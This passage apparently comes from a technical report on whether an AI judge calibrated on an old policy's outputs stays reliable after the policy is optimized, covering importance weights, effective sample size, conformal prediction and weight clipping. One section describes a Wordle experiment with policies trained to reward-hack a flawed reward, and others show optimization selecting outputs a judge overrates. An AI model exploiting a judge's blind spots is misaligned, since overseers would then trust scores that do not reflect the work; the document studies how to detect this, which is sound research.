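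Over a text of 200 tokens, 0.15 nats per token adds up to 30 nats. This again averages over the older copy's texts, so it doesn't directly give the number of labels required. If the log-ratios for whole texts were roughly normal, the average in the other direction would also be 30 nats, and exp(30) is about ten trillion. The paper also cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that the ESS for whole texts collapses before the KL divergence starts to grow.

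These runs let the two copies drift apart to study the consequences, so the difference between the copies is not typical of the difference between a finished model and its starting point. But the runs give reason to doubt that changes that seem small during training have only a small effect on whole-text weights.

### Overlap and cheating in a word game

A small experiment from August 2026 compared the overlap of policies that had changed for different reasons. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to play Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses to find a secret word. A green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The experimenter limited the game to 156 words, so the probability of every guess, and therefore every importance weight,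 could be computed exactly.

The equivalent of the calibration set was 2,000 games played by a policy trained with reinforcement learning to solve the puzzle. The policy guessed at random in 15% of turns, so every available word had a probability of at least about 0.1%. The experimenter then created other policies and reweighted the 2,000 games to estimate how well each would do on a flawed reward that gave more credit for yellow tiles than green ones. A policy counted as reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the intended task better) if it increased this reward but lowered a separate score for solving the puzzle quickly.

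| Policy | Training | ESS as a share of the games | Estimated reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant | Reinforcement learning, sound reward | 0.64 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.39–0.40 |
| Exposed to the flawed reward but not hacking | Reinforcement learning, flawed reward | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Worse player | Imitation of the model's own high-reward games | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Best honest improver | Imitation of a scripted solver | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
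| Mild hacker | Imitation of a scripted hacker | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Hacker that solves more games | Imitation of a partly hacking script | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Severe hacker | Imitation of a scripted hacker | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

All three hacking policies in this test had an ESS that rounds to zero, meaning that the 2,000 games were equivalent to fewer than ten. The honest improver's ESS was only slightly higher at 0.03, equivalent to about 60 games, and was also below the limit of 0.05 that the experimenter had set in advance. A policy that played worse had an ESS above that limit.

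The experimenter first classified an eighth policy as a hacker because its score for quick solving had dropped by 0.051. Two repetitions of the same training changed the score by only −0.002 and +0.002, so the experimenter withdrew the classification. This policy's ESS was also 0.00. Lost overlap therefore indicates that a policy has moved far from the data, but not that it is cheating.

The training methods probably explain much of the pattern. Seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning failed, including one without a KL penalty, so the experimenter had to train hackers on scripted games. The two policies trained by reinforcement learning kept the most overlap, the one that learned from the model's own games kept some, and those that learned from scripted games kept almost none, as Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation would predict. The experiment therefore can't show how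 much overlap a hacker produced by reinforcement learning would lose.

The honest improver lost its overlap in a different way from the hackers. Only 1% of its guesses were words that the original policy would almost never have chosen except at random, compared with 15–16% for the hackers. It mostly chose familiar words in different proportions, and over six turns this reduced the ESS to 0.03. The experimenter suggests that the share of unfamiliar guesses could help decide which policies to examine first. The withdrawn hacker weakens this idea, since 12% of its guesses were unfamiliar even though it solved puzzles about as quickly as the model it came from.

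The experimenter also compared a hacker with an honest policy whose weights had a similar variance. The honest policy was the harmless variant with less random sampling, and it solved 69% of puzzles, compared with 58% for the original policy. None of six statistics based on the weights met the experimenter's preset criterion for detecting hacking rather than just distance. The ESS came closest to meeting it and was lower for the hacker than for the honest policy throughout, but it did not follow the gap between flawed reward and true performance closely enough.

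A low ESS did not always mean a bad estimate, either. The estimated reward matched the actual reward to two decimal places for the severe hacker and the honest improver, but was off by 0.12 for the mild hacker. The experimenter could not have known which estimates to trust without playing new games. Similarly, a developer with an AI judge cannot know which estimates to trust until people label some of the new outputs.

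The experiment used a very small model, one flawed reward and, for these estimates, a single random seed. It involved no AI judge or human raters. Its exact figures are unlikely to carry over to other systems. The loss of overlap over just six choices is still notable, because an ordinary answer involves hundreds of choices from a much larger vocabulary.

### Judges tested on unseen models

The most direct evidence against the pessimistic view comes from a test by Jung and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' prompts, each with answers from two models. They randomly divided the data into two parts with no models in common, calibrated their cascade of judges on one part, and tested it on the other without any reweighting. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits with delta = 0.1.

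| Target agreement | Average agreement | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The judges met every target in at least 90% of splits, just as they would if P and Q were the same. But unfamiliar models reduced the acceptance rate. At the 85% target, it fell from 63.2% when the same models appeared in both parts to 55.4% when they did not.

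This result matters because the importance weights in this test would probably have been extreme. Different models give very different probabilities to the same long text, and each case contains two such texts. A weighted procedure might have certified nothing here, yet the unweighted one worked. Extreme weights mean that the calibration labels provide little statistical evidence about the new outputs, not that the judge has become worse at assessing them. Here, the judge's error rate seems to have changed very little from one group of models to another.

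But a random split is a much easier test than optimization. Both groups of models came from the same pool, and any split was as likely as the same split with the calibration and test models swapped. The test models were therefore no more likely to be hard to judge than the calibration models. Each group also mixed outputs from several models, so one model's peculiarities had limited influence. Most importantly, nobody selected the test outputs for their high scores from the judge.

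Optimizing against a judge's score favors outputs that the judge overrates. Suppose that, for every prompt, the top-scoring 2% of the starting model's outputs are of a kind that the judge overrates. The judge accepts all outputs and disagrees with people on half of this group and 6% of the rest, so its selective error is 6.9%. If an unrelated model produces this kind of output 3% of the time, the error rises only to 7.3%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 outputs from the starting model raises the group's share to 28%, because at least one of the 16 belongs to the group with probability 1 − 0.98^16. The selective error then rises to 18%.

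At that level, importance weighting could still detect the problem, since the calibration set would contain about ten outputs of this kind. If the overrated group is instead the top 0.1% and the developer uses best-of-256, the group grows to 23% of the outputs the judge must assess, but 61% of calibration sets with 500 labels contain no example of it. This happens even though no weight exceeds 256 and the old policy could produce every output the new one can.

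## Vacuous thresholds and near-total abstention

When a calibration set barely covers the outputs that now matter, a procedure can keep its guarantee only by ruling out fewer verdicts. A conformal method keeps both verdicts in the prediction set. A method that certifies a confidence threshold rejects every candidate threshold, so the judge abstains on every output. The guarantee still holds in both cases, but it is vacuous because the judge decides nothing.

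### When the cut-off becomes infinite

Weighted conformal prediction keeps both verdicts, whatever the human labels are, when the new output has more than 10% of the total weight. The calibration outputs then have less than 90%, so their weights cannot add up to 0.90 and the threshold is infinite.

Let W be the sum of the calibration weights and w the weight of the new output. The cut-off is infinite when w/(W + w) > alpha, or

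w > W · alpha/(1 − alpha).

Weights average 1 under P, so W is about 500 for 500 labels, and the limit on an output's weight is 500/9, or about 56. With a 95% target the limit falls to about 26, so a stricter guarantee becomes vacuous at a lower weight. An output of weight w needs about 9w labels for a finite cut-off at 90% and 19w at 95%. The condition does not depend on how humans label the outputs, so a developer who knows the weights can check it before paying for labels.

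In the example where the old policy writes one table in 10,000 outputs, each table has a weight of 4,000. If none of the 500 calibration outputs is a table, W is about 300, and a new table's share of the total weight is 4,000/4,300, or 93%. A finite cut-off requires W to reach 36,000, which takes about 36,000 labels. Even then, only about half of calibration sets that size contain the four or more tables needed.

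Best-of-N sampling can produce infinite cut-offs even without such a rare category. For a single output, no weight exceeds N, so with 500 labels infinite cut-offs begin when N is around 56. When a judge compares two best-of-N outputs, the weights can reach N². If F is the winner's score rank, F^N is uniform between 0 and 1, which gives the following shares for 500 labels, a 90% target and a W of exactly 500.

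| N | Single outputs with an infinite cut-off | Pairs with an infinite cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 48% |
| 64 | 13% | 93% |
| 256 | 78% | 99% |

When selection is strong, most calibration sets contain too few of the outputs with the largest weights, so W is usually below 500 and the true shares are usually somewhat higher. The 48% figure matters most in practice, because best-of-16 is moderate optimization and many AI judges compare pairs.

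The same thing happens in a simulation in *Conformal prediction with localization* (2019), which shifted a bell curve by three standard deviations and calibrated on 500 points. With a 90% target and W at 500, the formula makes the cut-off infinite for values above 2.84, which is 56% of the shifted distribution. The paper compares ordinary weighted conformal prediction with a localized version, in which only calibration points with weights similar to the new point's affect the cut-off. Localization stops a few heavily weighted points from setting the cut-off for distant outputs, but it cannot supply labels for those outputs. It made the intervals less volatile but produced more infinite intervals for values above 2.

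### Infinite sets for designed proteins

Protein design provides an observed case. An engineer trains a model to predict a protein's fitness, a desirable property such as brightness, and then samples new sequences that the model rates highly. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) sampled sequences with probability proportional to exp(strength × predicted fitness). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty targets the same exponential tilt, with predicted fitness as the reward and the strength in place of 1/β. They note that design tends to put considerable probability where the training distribution has little.

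Their first experiment used a fluorescent protein for which other researchers had measured all 8,192 variants at thirteen positions. Each trial had 96, 192 or 384 labelled sequences and a 90% target. Coverage never exceeded 92.4%, but the intervals widened as the strength increased. At a strength of 6 with 96 or 192 labels, and at a strength of 4 with 96, many intervals were finite but contained the entire range of measured fitness, so they ruled out nothing.

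In this experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues used the same labels to train the model that designed the sequences and to calibrate the intervals. The target distribution therefore depended on the calibration labels. Ordinary importance weighting has no formal guarantee under this dependence, so they recomputed the weights for each way of leaving one label out. A developer who trains a policy on the judge's calibration labels creates the same dependence, and can avoid it by keeping separate labels for calibration.

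The second experiment used separate data on the protein shell of a virus that carries genes in gene therapy. Fitness meant the shell's ability to package its genetic cargo. The researchers had more than eight million labelled sequences and used 10,000 of them for calibration in each of 500 trials.

| Strength of optimization | Share of designed sequences with an infinite set |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | near zero |
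| 5 and 6 | rising |
| 7 | more than 17% |

Coverage was very close to 90% at every strength. The weighted method therefore met its guarantee, but it ruled out nothing for about one designed sequence in six. The experiment used 20 times as many labels as the running example, and its sequences vary at only seven positions, whereas a long text varies at hundreds.

Fannjiang and colleagues use the infinite sets to judge how strongly to optimize. They suggest that a strength of 4 or 5 acceptably balances high predicted fitness against certainty, and that a strength of 7 moves too far from the training data. An AI developer could similarly stop optimizing a policy before the judge begins to return both verdicts too often. But Prinster and colleagues warn that choosing a policy by its prediction sets makes the policy depend on the calibration data in a way the coverage guarantee does not allow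 for. The developer could avoid this by counting infinite cut-offs on separate, unlabelled outputs from both policies and fixing the amount of optimization before using the calibration set.

### Errors behind 90% coverage

A set containing both verdicts counts as a success, so infinite cut-offs allow a higher error rate among the single verdicts. Coverage of 90% allows 10 errors per 100 outputs. If tables make up 40% of outputs and the judge returns both verdicts for each one, all 10 errors can fall among the other 60 outputs. One in six of the verdicts that someone would act on may then be wrong.

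The largest error rate that the guarantee permits among single verdicts is alpha divided by their share of all outputs.

| Outputs with both verdicts | Highest permitted error rate among single verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 17% | 12% |
| 40% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 90% | 100% |

In the last row, every verdict the judge commits to could be wrong without lowering coverage below 90%. The protein results fit the second row. If 17% of the sets are infinite and overall coverage is 90%, the finite sets must miss the true value about 12% of the time.

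This is the highest error rate the guarantee permits, and the actual rate can be lower. In the example with tables, about 95% of calibration sets contain no table. In those cases, the cut-off for short answers and long arguments comes only from labels for such outputs, and it misses about 10% of them. That is about 6 errors per 100 outputs overall, or about 94% coverage. A developer could not claim this lower error rate from the theorem alone.

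Raising the coverage target helps less than it seems to, because it can also reduce the share of single verdicts. To keep the error rate at or below 10% among the 60% of outputs that get a single verdict, the developer needs 94% coverage. At that target, the weight at which cut-offs become infinite falls from about 56 to about 32, so more outputs may get both verdicts. With fewer single verdicts, the required target rises again.

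### No threshold passes

A guarantee on selective error does not count abstentions as successes, but it can become vacuous for the whole judge. Rejection sampling keeps about n/B of the n labels, and a threshold needs at least 22 accepted labels even when there are no disagreements, so n must be at least about 22B. With 100 surviving labels, the threshold allows up to five disagreements.

| Shift | B | Labels needed for 22 to survive | Labels needed for 100 to survive |
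|---|---|---|---|
| Mild change in the mix of prompts | 1.8 | 40 | 180 |
| Best-of-16, single outputs | 16 | 350 | 1,600 |
| Best-of-16, pairs | 256 | 5,600 | 25,600 |
| Tables, one in 10,000 under P | 4,000 | 88,000 | 400,000 |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | at least 22,000 | at least 480,000 | at least 2.2 million |

These figures assume that the judge accepts every surviving output. If it accepts only half, the developer needs twice as many labels.

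With 500 labels, B can be at most about 23, which is just enough to cover single best-of-16 outputs. About 31 labels remain for these outputs, so a threshold fails if the judge disagrees with people on even one. A judge whose true selective error is 3%, less than a third of the limit, would agree with people on all 31 only about 39% of the time. A very good judge would therefore abstain on everything for most calibration sets.

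In the protein experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues used rejection sampling to obtain designed sequences with known fitness for testing. Of 990,000 labelled sequences, the sampling kept several thousand at a strength of 1 but fewer than ten at a strength of 7. At the latter rate, almost a million human labels for an AI judge would yield fewer than the required 22.

The betting test keeps every label, but its minimum is about the same. At the largest safe stake, each agreement multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + w/(9B). To turn 1 unit into 10, the weights of the accepted labels must add up to at least 9B · ln 10, or about 20.7B, even if every label agrees with the judge. In the example with rare tables, 500 agreements on ordinary outputs turn 1 unit into about 1.008.

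The procedure therefore certifies no threshold, and the judge abstains on short answers and long arguments as well as on tables. The judge may be excellent at short answers and long arguments, for which the developer has hundreds of labels. But a single threshold applies to all outputs, and every threshold has to pass a test that allows for a weight of 4,000. Weighted conformal prediction would still give single verdicts on many ordinary outputs.

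Prediction sets have the same difficulty when the guarantee must hold for most calibration sets instead of on average. To allow for an unlucky calibration set, Pournaderi raises the coverage target above 1 − alpha by a margin that shrinks as the number of calibration labels grows. If the margin reaches alpha, the target is 100% and every prediction set contains every possible label, which Pournaderi calls "valid but uninformative". When alpha and delta are both 0.05 and no weight exceeds 4, one version of the margin needs at least 1,100 calibration labels to stay below alpha, and a cruder version needs 9,600. For single best-of-16 outputs, with alpha and delta both at 0.10, a version that takes more account of how the weights are distributed still needs about 770, but the running example has only 500.

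### Clipping the weights

A few very large weights cause most of this trouble, so a developer might cap them. Tibshirani and colleagues had already capped weights as a practical fix for unstable estimates of them. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, worked out how a cap affects the guarantee and how to compensate for that effect. Their method has three steps, where C is the cap.

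1. Estimate the clipped weight, min(w, C), directly from unlabelled outputs of P and Q.
2. Average the estimated clipped weights over further unlabelled outputs of P. The amount by which this average falls short of 1 is an estimate of the clipping bias.
3. Run weighted conformal prediction with the clipped weights and a target of 1 − alpha + bias + 3ε, where ε is the allowance for errors in the estimated weights.

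The clipping bias is

1 − E_P[min(w, C)].

True weights average 1 under P, so the bias is the share of Q that clipping removes. In the worst case, the prediction sets for all of those outputs miss the human label, so the target rises by the full bias. Coverage then averages at least 1 − alpha if the developer's family of possible weight functions includes the true one. For a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, the target rises by 5ε instead of 3ε. The number of labels required then depends on C and ε, and no longer on the largest weight or the chi-squared divergence.

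The first step matters when the developer has to learn the weights. If some kind of output is rare under P but common enough under Q, the unlabelled sample from P may contain none while the sample from Q contains several. Wang and Goel give conditions under which this happens at least 23% of the time, and show that a standard estimator then gives such outputs the largest allowed weight. Estimating a clipped weight limits this effect.

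Clipping works well in one of their examples. Under P, the input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and its weight is 1/(2√x), which grows without limit near zero. The chi-squared divergence is infinite, so ordinary weighting is unstable, and ignoring the shift could lower coverage by up to 25 points. But clipping the weights at C introduces a bias of only 1/(4C). With a cap of 10, the bias is 2.5 points, so the target rises from 90% to 92.5% to compensate. The bias is small because inputs with weights above 10 make up just 5% of Q.

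Wang and Goel also tested the method on iWildCam, a set of 203,029 wildlife camera photographs in which a classifier has to recognize 182 species. The calibration and test photographs came from different locations, and the target coverage was 80%. Over 30 trials, the average coverage of unweighted conformal prediction was significantly below the target. Ordinary and clipped weights both averaged close to 80%, and coverage varied least with clipped weights. Clipping led to significant undercoverage with caps of 40 and 80, but not with lower caps.

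This is good evidence that clipping helps when a developer must estimate the weights, but weaker evidence about outputs that P hardly ever produces. Nobody knows the photographs' true weights, so we cannot tell from this result how much of the target distribution the calibration data does not cover.

### The poorly covered share has to be smaller than alpha

In the rare-tables example, a cap of 50 cuts each table's weight from 4,000 to 50 and leaves all the other weights at about 0.6. The clipped weights average 0.0001 × 50 + 0.6 = 0.605, so the bias is 0.395. The target becomes 0.90 + 0.395, or 129.5%. No finite cut-off can reach that, so every set contains both verdicts, even for the short answers and long arguments that ordinary weighting could still handle.

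If the developer clips the weights but leaves the target at 90%, the cut-offs are finite again. The judge may then give single verdicts on tables, but the theorem guarantees coverage of only 90 − 39.5 = 50.5%.

A higher cap does not solve the problem. To bring the target below 100%, C has to exceed 3,000, which is three quarters of the original weight. At that cap, one table in the calibration set would still outweigh all the other labels combined.

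The same reasoning applies to any poorly covered group of outputs. If the group has a share b of P and a share s of Q, capping its weight at C leaves a bias of s − b·C. With 500 labels, a cap much above 56 would give a single label more than a tenth of the total weight. At a cap of 56, b·C is less than 0.01 for a group as rare as the tables, so the bias is almost equal to s. Clipping therefore helps only if s is smaller than alpha, the error the developer has agreed to tolerate, because otherwise the target of 1 − alpha + s is at least 100%.

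Wang and Goel acknowledge this difficulty with a simpler example. There are two possible inputs, and Q gives each a probability of one half. As P's probability for the first input approaches zero, no fixed cap keeps the bias small.

In another example, a tiny region supplies an extra 10% of Q and the coverage target is 90%, so the region's extra share equals the allowed miss rate. With ordinary weights, about 1% of calibration sets of a certain size contain a label from the region, and this label can pull the cut-off so low that coverage drops to about 10%. Any moderate cap on the weights prevents this drop, but the clipping bias is then close to 10%. The target therefore rises to about 100%, and the prediction sets become vacuous because they contain all or nearly all labels.

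When the group is small enough for clipping to work, the best cap depends on the number of labels. In Pournaderi's example of a rare subgroup that grows to about 1% of Q, with alpha at 5%, a cap of 1 uses up only one of the five percentage points. Under the paper's selection rule, rejection sampling uses this lowest cap with up to 5,000 labels but no cap with 20,000. More labels reduce the sampling error that clipping is meant to limit, but not the bias that clipping adds.

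For selective error, the upper limit on s is again alpha, and for most judges it is lower. Suppose the judge accepts the whole poorly covered group and is wrong about all of it. The group then adds (1 − alpha)·s to the weighted average, which has to stay at or below zero. The other outputs can lower the average by at most alpha·(1 − s), and only if the judge accepts all of them and makes no mistakes. In that case the total is s − alpha, which is at or below zero exactly when s ≤ alpha. If the judge makes errors or abstains on some of the other outputs, the limit is lower. In the earlier example with tables, it was about 3.3% of Q instead of 10%.

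Optimization also tends to give high weights to a large share of the new policy's outputs. Under best-of-16 sampling, 39% of them have weights above 10. Capping the weights at 10 uses up 8.6 of the 10 percentage points in alpha but raises the effective sample size of 500 labels only from 61 to 67.

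## Why a high effective sample size can hide missing data

Importance weighting can fail without an obvious sign such as the judge abstaining on every output. The procedure can certify a lenient threshold with weights that look well behaved, even though a large share of the new policy's outputs resemble nothing in the calibration set. Developers usually check for trouble with the effective sample size (ESS), but the ESS can be perfect even when this coverage is missing.

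### Calibration sets without a table have the highest ESS

Suppose again that tables make up one in 10,000 of the old policy's outputs and 40% of the new policy's. Each table has a weight of 4,000, and every other output has a weight of 0.6. The ESS of 500 labels depends on how many of the labeled calibration outputs are tables.

| Tables among the 500 labels | Share of calibration sets | ESS | Average raw weight |
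|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 500 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 16.6 |

A set without tables has 500 equal weights, so its ESS is 500, the maximum, although it has no information about 40% of Q. The few sets that include tables have an ESS of one or two. A developer who drew several calibration sets and kept the one with the highest ESS would almost always keep one without tables. The ESS measures only how evenly the sampled outputs share the total weight, so outputs missing from the sample don't affect it.

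When the weights are exact, weighted conformal prediction still protects the developer by setting an infinite cut-off for tables, and rejection sampling with the true maximum weight, B = 4,000, still certifies nothing.

If a developer takes B from the calibration set, where the largest weight is 0.6, rejection sampling keeps all 500 labels and no longer protects the developer. If the judge accepts 400 of these outputs and disagrees with people on 24, the upper bound on its error is just under 8%, and the threshold passes. But if the judge also accepts every table and is wrong about 30% of them, its selective error under Q is 16.9%, and the developer cannot detect this from the labels or the ESS.

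### The average weight as a check

The average of the raw weights can hint at the missing data. Exact weights average 1 under P, but in a set without tables they average 0.60, and the missing 0.40 is the tables' share of Q. A developer can see this before anyone labels an output.

Normalizing the weights removes this evidence, because all 500 outputs then have equal shares, as they would if P and Q were the same. The shortfall is also not visible in the ESS, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the ESS.

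Pournaderi points out that the standard weighted cut-off does not use the known fact that the weights' true average is 1. A correction based on this fact can reduce the sampling error in large calibration sets, but the corrected cut-off loses the exact coverage guarantee. The correction cannot help a calibration set without tables, because it relates differences in weight to differences in score, and here all 500 weights are equal.

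The developer can also compute weights for a few of the new policy's outputs. Among 20, at least one will almost certainly be a table with a weight of 4,000. This is probably the easiest way to discover the problem, but many ESS reports cover only the calibration outputs.

### Why heavy-tailed weights make the average unreliable

Even when the calibration data cover all of Q, the average weight varies from sample to sample. Its standard error is √(χ²/n), where χ² is the variance of the weights under P. For single outputs under best-of-16 sampling, this is about 0.12 with 500 labels. An average of 0.90 could therefore be due to a missing tenth of Q or to chance.

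When the old policy rarely writes tables, the standard error is about 1.8, so an average of 0.60 is not unusual. The developer would also get 0.60 if the old policy could never write one. The average can show that this sample represents Q badly, but not whether a larger sample from P would help.

A developer who estimates the standard error from the sample gets a very different answer, because all 500 observed weights are equal and so have zero variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that variance estimated from the sample is inherently unreliable for judging whether importance sampling has converged.

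The average weight can also be close to 1 by accident. Suppose the new policy's outputs are 20% tables and 20% computer code, while the old policy writes a table once in 10,000 outputs and code once in 1,000, so each piece of code has a weight of 200. About 29% of calibration sets with 500 labels contain exactly one piece of code and no tables. In those sets, the code contributes 0.40 to the average instead of its expected 0.20, and the other outputs contribute 0.60. The average is then almost exactly 1, even though the tables, a fifth of Q, are missing.

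The ESS in this case is only about 6, so it reveals a problem that the average does not. The two checks work better together, provided the weights are exact. If all 500 raw weights lay between 0.9 and 1.1, outputs with weights in that range would almost certainly make up at least 99% of P, and therefore at least 89% of Q. The rest of Q, up to 11%, could still include a missing group as large as alpha.

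Clipping the weights makes the average-weight check steadier. Wang and Goel use the shortfall in the average clipped weight to adjust their coverage target, but a developer can also treat it as a warning of missing data. With a cap of 10, the set with one piece of code has an average clipped weight of 0.62, a shortfall of 0.38. This is close to the true shortfall of 0.39 because a single heavily weighted output can no longer raise the average enough to offset the absence of another.

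Wang and Goel also prove a bound on how quickly this estimate converges. With exact weights and a cap of 10, if the developer averages over 50,000 outputs from P, the bound is about 3.5 percentage points at 90% confidence. With only 500 outputs, it is about 41 points, which is almost useless. However, these outputs need no human labels, so collecting 50,000 may be practical.

### Weights from log-probabilities and from classifiers

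All of these checks assume the developer has the right weights. For text, weights come from the models' log-probabilities or from a classifier, and the two methods behave differently when the policies produce completely different outputs.

The log-probabilities come from teacher forcing, which means feeding an existing text to a model and reading off the probability of each token. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) reported in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for chat models. Among companies that host open-weight models, they found only one with reliable support.

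If the new policy would almost never write any of the old policy's outputs, all the calibration weights are close to zero, and so is their average. Normalization hides this too, but usually leaves a low ESS. Suppose the two largest log-weights are −200 and −205. After normalization, the first output has 148 times the weight of the second, even though both are almost impossible under the new policy. If truncated sampling makes every weight exactly zero, normalization divides by zero. Pournaderi sets the cut-off to infinity in that case, so every prediction set contains every label.

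A classifier's odds can hide missing data completely. Suppose the classifier separates the two sources perfectly, but the software keeps its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability. Every calibration output then has the same odds, 0.01/0.99 or about 0.01, so the ESS is 500 out of 500.

A classifier that cannot tell the sources apart gives every output odds of 1, and the ESS is again 500. After normalization, the calibration weights are identical in the two cases, even though P and Q look the same in one and have nothing in common in the other. The developer can distinguish the cases by checking the classifier's accuracy on outputs it was not trained on, or its odds for new outputs.

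A classifier with too few features causes a problem that is harder to notice. In the earlier case, 40% of the new policy's outputs are tables and the old policy never writes any. If the tables are as long as the long arguments, a classifier that uses only length gives short outputs a weight of 0.2 and long ones a weight of 1.8, just as in the mild shift. These weights average 1 and 500 labels have an ESS of about 305, so both checks pass even though the calibration set contains no tables.

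Some estimators force the weights to average 1. Least-squares importance fitting, the standard method that Wang and Goel modify, minimizes half the average squared weight over outputs of P minus the average weight over outputs of Q. If the developer's family of weight functions allows adding any constant, adding a small constant a to the weights changes this quantity by a × (average weight under P − 1) + a²/2. The minimum therefore requires the fitted weights to average exactly 1 over the sample from P, so that average can't show whether P covers Q.

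### How much coverage wrong weights can cost

Lei and Candès (2021) proved a bound on the coverage that weighted conformal prediction loses when it uses estimated weights ŵ instead of the true weights w. As Wang and Goel state it, the expected loss is at most

E_P[|ŵ − w|],

the average error of the weights under P.

A classifier that cannot recognize the rare tables might give every output a weight of 1. That weight is off by 0.4 for ordinary outputs, which are nearly all of the cases, and by 3,999 for tables, which are one case in 10,000. Each group adds about 0.4 to the average error, for a total of about 0.8, so the bound allows a loss of up to 80 percentage points. Pournaderi describes the result in terms of total variation distance, which is half the average error when both sets of weights average 1, or 40 points here.

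The smaller figure is close to the worst case. A new table now has only 1/501 of the total weight, so the infinite cut-off no longer protects the developer. If the cut-off covers 90% of ordinary outputs and misses every table, coverage falls 36 points to 54%.

A developer cannot compute this bound from the calibration set because it requires the true weights. Even with the true weights, a developer whose set contained no tables would see only half of the average error. Wang and Goel note that it is difficult to prove the error is small when the true weights can be very large, because rare outputs can then account for much of the error.

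A cut-off with less sampling error can also be misleading, because the weights may still be wrong. Pournaderi shows that fitting the weights partly on the calibration outputs can make the weighted score distribution vary less than it would with the true weights. But it varies around the distribution that the fitted weights describe, which may not be Q.

### An experiment with nearly 5,000 prompts

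Landesberg and Narayan tested importance weighting on real language-model outputs. They had five policies answer 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base policy, whose outputs serve as the calibration data, was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The others were the same model and system prompt with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy told to give poor, confusing answers. They excluded 39 prompts because of missing or faulty log-probabilities, which left 4,961.

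GPT-5 stood in for human raters and scored every answer from 0 to 100. A much cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored the same answers. The researchers estimated each policy's average GPT-5 score using GPT-5's scores for between 5% and 100% of the answers. They varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and repeated each setting with 50 random seeds.

The weighted estimates used only the base policy's outputs. The alternative method generated fresh outputs from each policy, scored them with the cheap judge, and converted those scores to GPT-5's scale using the labelled sample. The main test was how often each method ranked two policies correctly.

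| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Base policy's outputs, normalized raw weights | 38% |
| Base policy's outputs, stabilized weights | 47% |
| Fresh outputs, judge's scores without conversion | 91% |
| Fresh outputs, converted scores adjusted for answer length | 94% |

Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. A method that always put the deliberately unhelpful policy last and guessed on every other pair would get 70%, so the weighted estimates often failed to identify even that policy as the worst. A method that combined fresh outputs with weighted old ones also scored 94%, so adding the old outputs did not help.

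The ESS suggested that stabilization had worked very well.

| New policy | Raw ESS | ESS after stabilization | Old outputs typical of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Much of this increase comes from how stabilization works. It replaces each raw weight with one that depends only on the judge's score. One candidate weight rises with the score, another falls as the score rises, and an optional third is 1 for every output. The method mixes the candidates to minimize the variance of the estimate, then rescales the result to average 1. By default, it also limits the variance of the weights to 1. Because the ESS is n/(1 + variance), this limit alone guarantees an ESS of at least 50%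 of n, whatever the data.

Giving every output a weight of 1 would produce a perfect ESS while ignoring the new policy. Each policy's estimate would then be the base policy's average score. Something close to this probably happened in the experiment. On the four ordinary policies, stabilization cut the typical error of the weighted estimates from 0.160 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about the same error as with fresh outputs. Those policies had similar true averages, so an estimate near the base policy's score was close to correct for all of them but contained almost no information about which were better.

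### The precision bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error of a weighted average. Take any group of outputs that makes up a share s of Q and a share b of P. Within the group, the weights average s/b. Their contribution to the average squared weight is therefore

(s²/b) · (1 + χ²_group),

where χ²_group measures how much Q and P differ inside the group. Suppose that the label for any given text in the group varies with a standard deviation of at least σ, for instance because raters disagree with each other. This variation, multiplied by the squared weights, sets a minimum for the variance of each weighted label. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

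standard error ≥ σ · (s/√(b·n)) · √(1 + χ²_group).

For the rare tables, s is 0.40, b is 0.0001 and χ²_group is zero because all tables have the same weight. If a rater has a 20% chance of disagreeing with the judge about any given table, σ is 0.4. With 500 labels, the standard error of the estimated error rate is at least 72 percentage points. Reducing this minimum to 2 points would take 640,000 labels. Yet the ESS is perfect in 95% of calibration sets with 500 labels.

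The bound has two limitations. First, if every rater would give the same label to the same text, σ is zero and so is the bound, even though a sample can still miss the whole group. Landesberg and Narayan did not have GPT-5 score the same answer repeatedly, so σ cannot be estimated from their experiment. Second, the proof uses the exact weights. Stabilizing the weights introduces bias but can reduce the standard error below the bound, so the bound alone does not explain why the stabilized estimates failed. Bias toward the base policy's average seems a better explanation.

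### How often old outputs look typical of the new policy

To measure coverage, Landesberg and Narayan compute how improbable each text is under the new policy, using the average negative log-probability per token. They set a limit that 90% of the new policy's own outputs stay within, then measure the share of the old policy's outputs that also stay within it. This share, shown in the last column of the table above, was between 19% and 49% for the three policies that really differed from the base policy. They recommend not relying on weighted old outputs when the share is below 70%.

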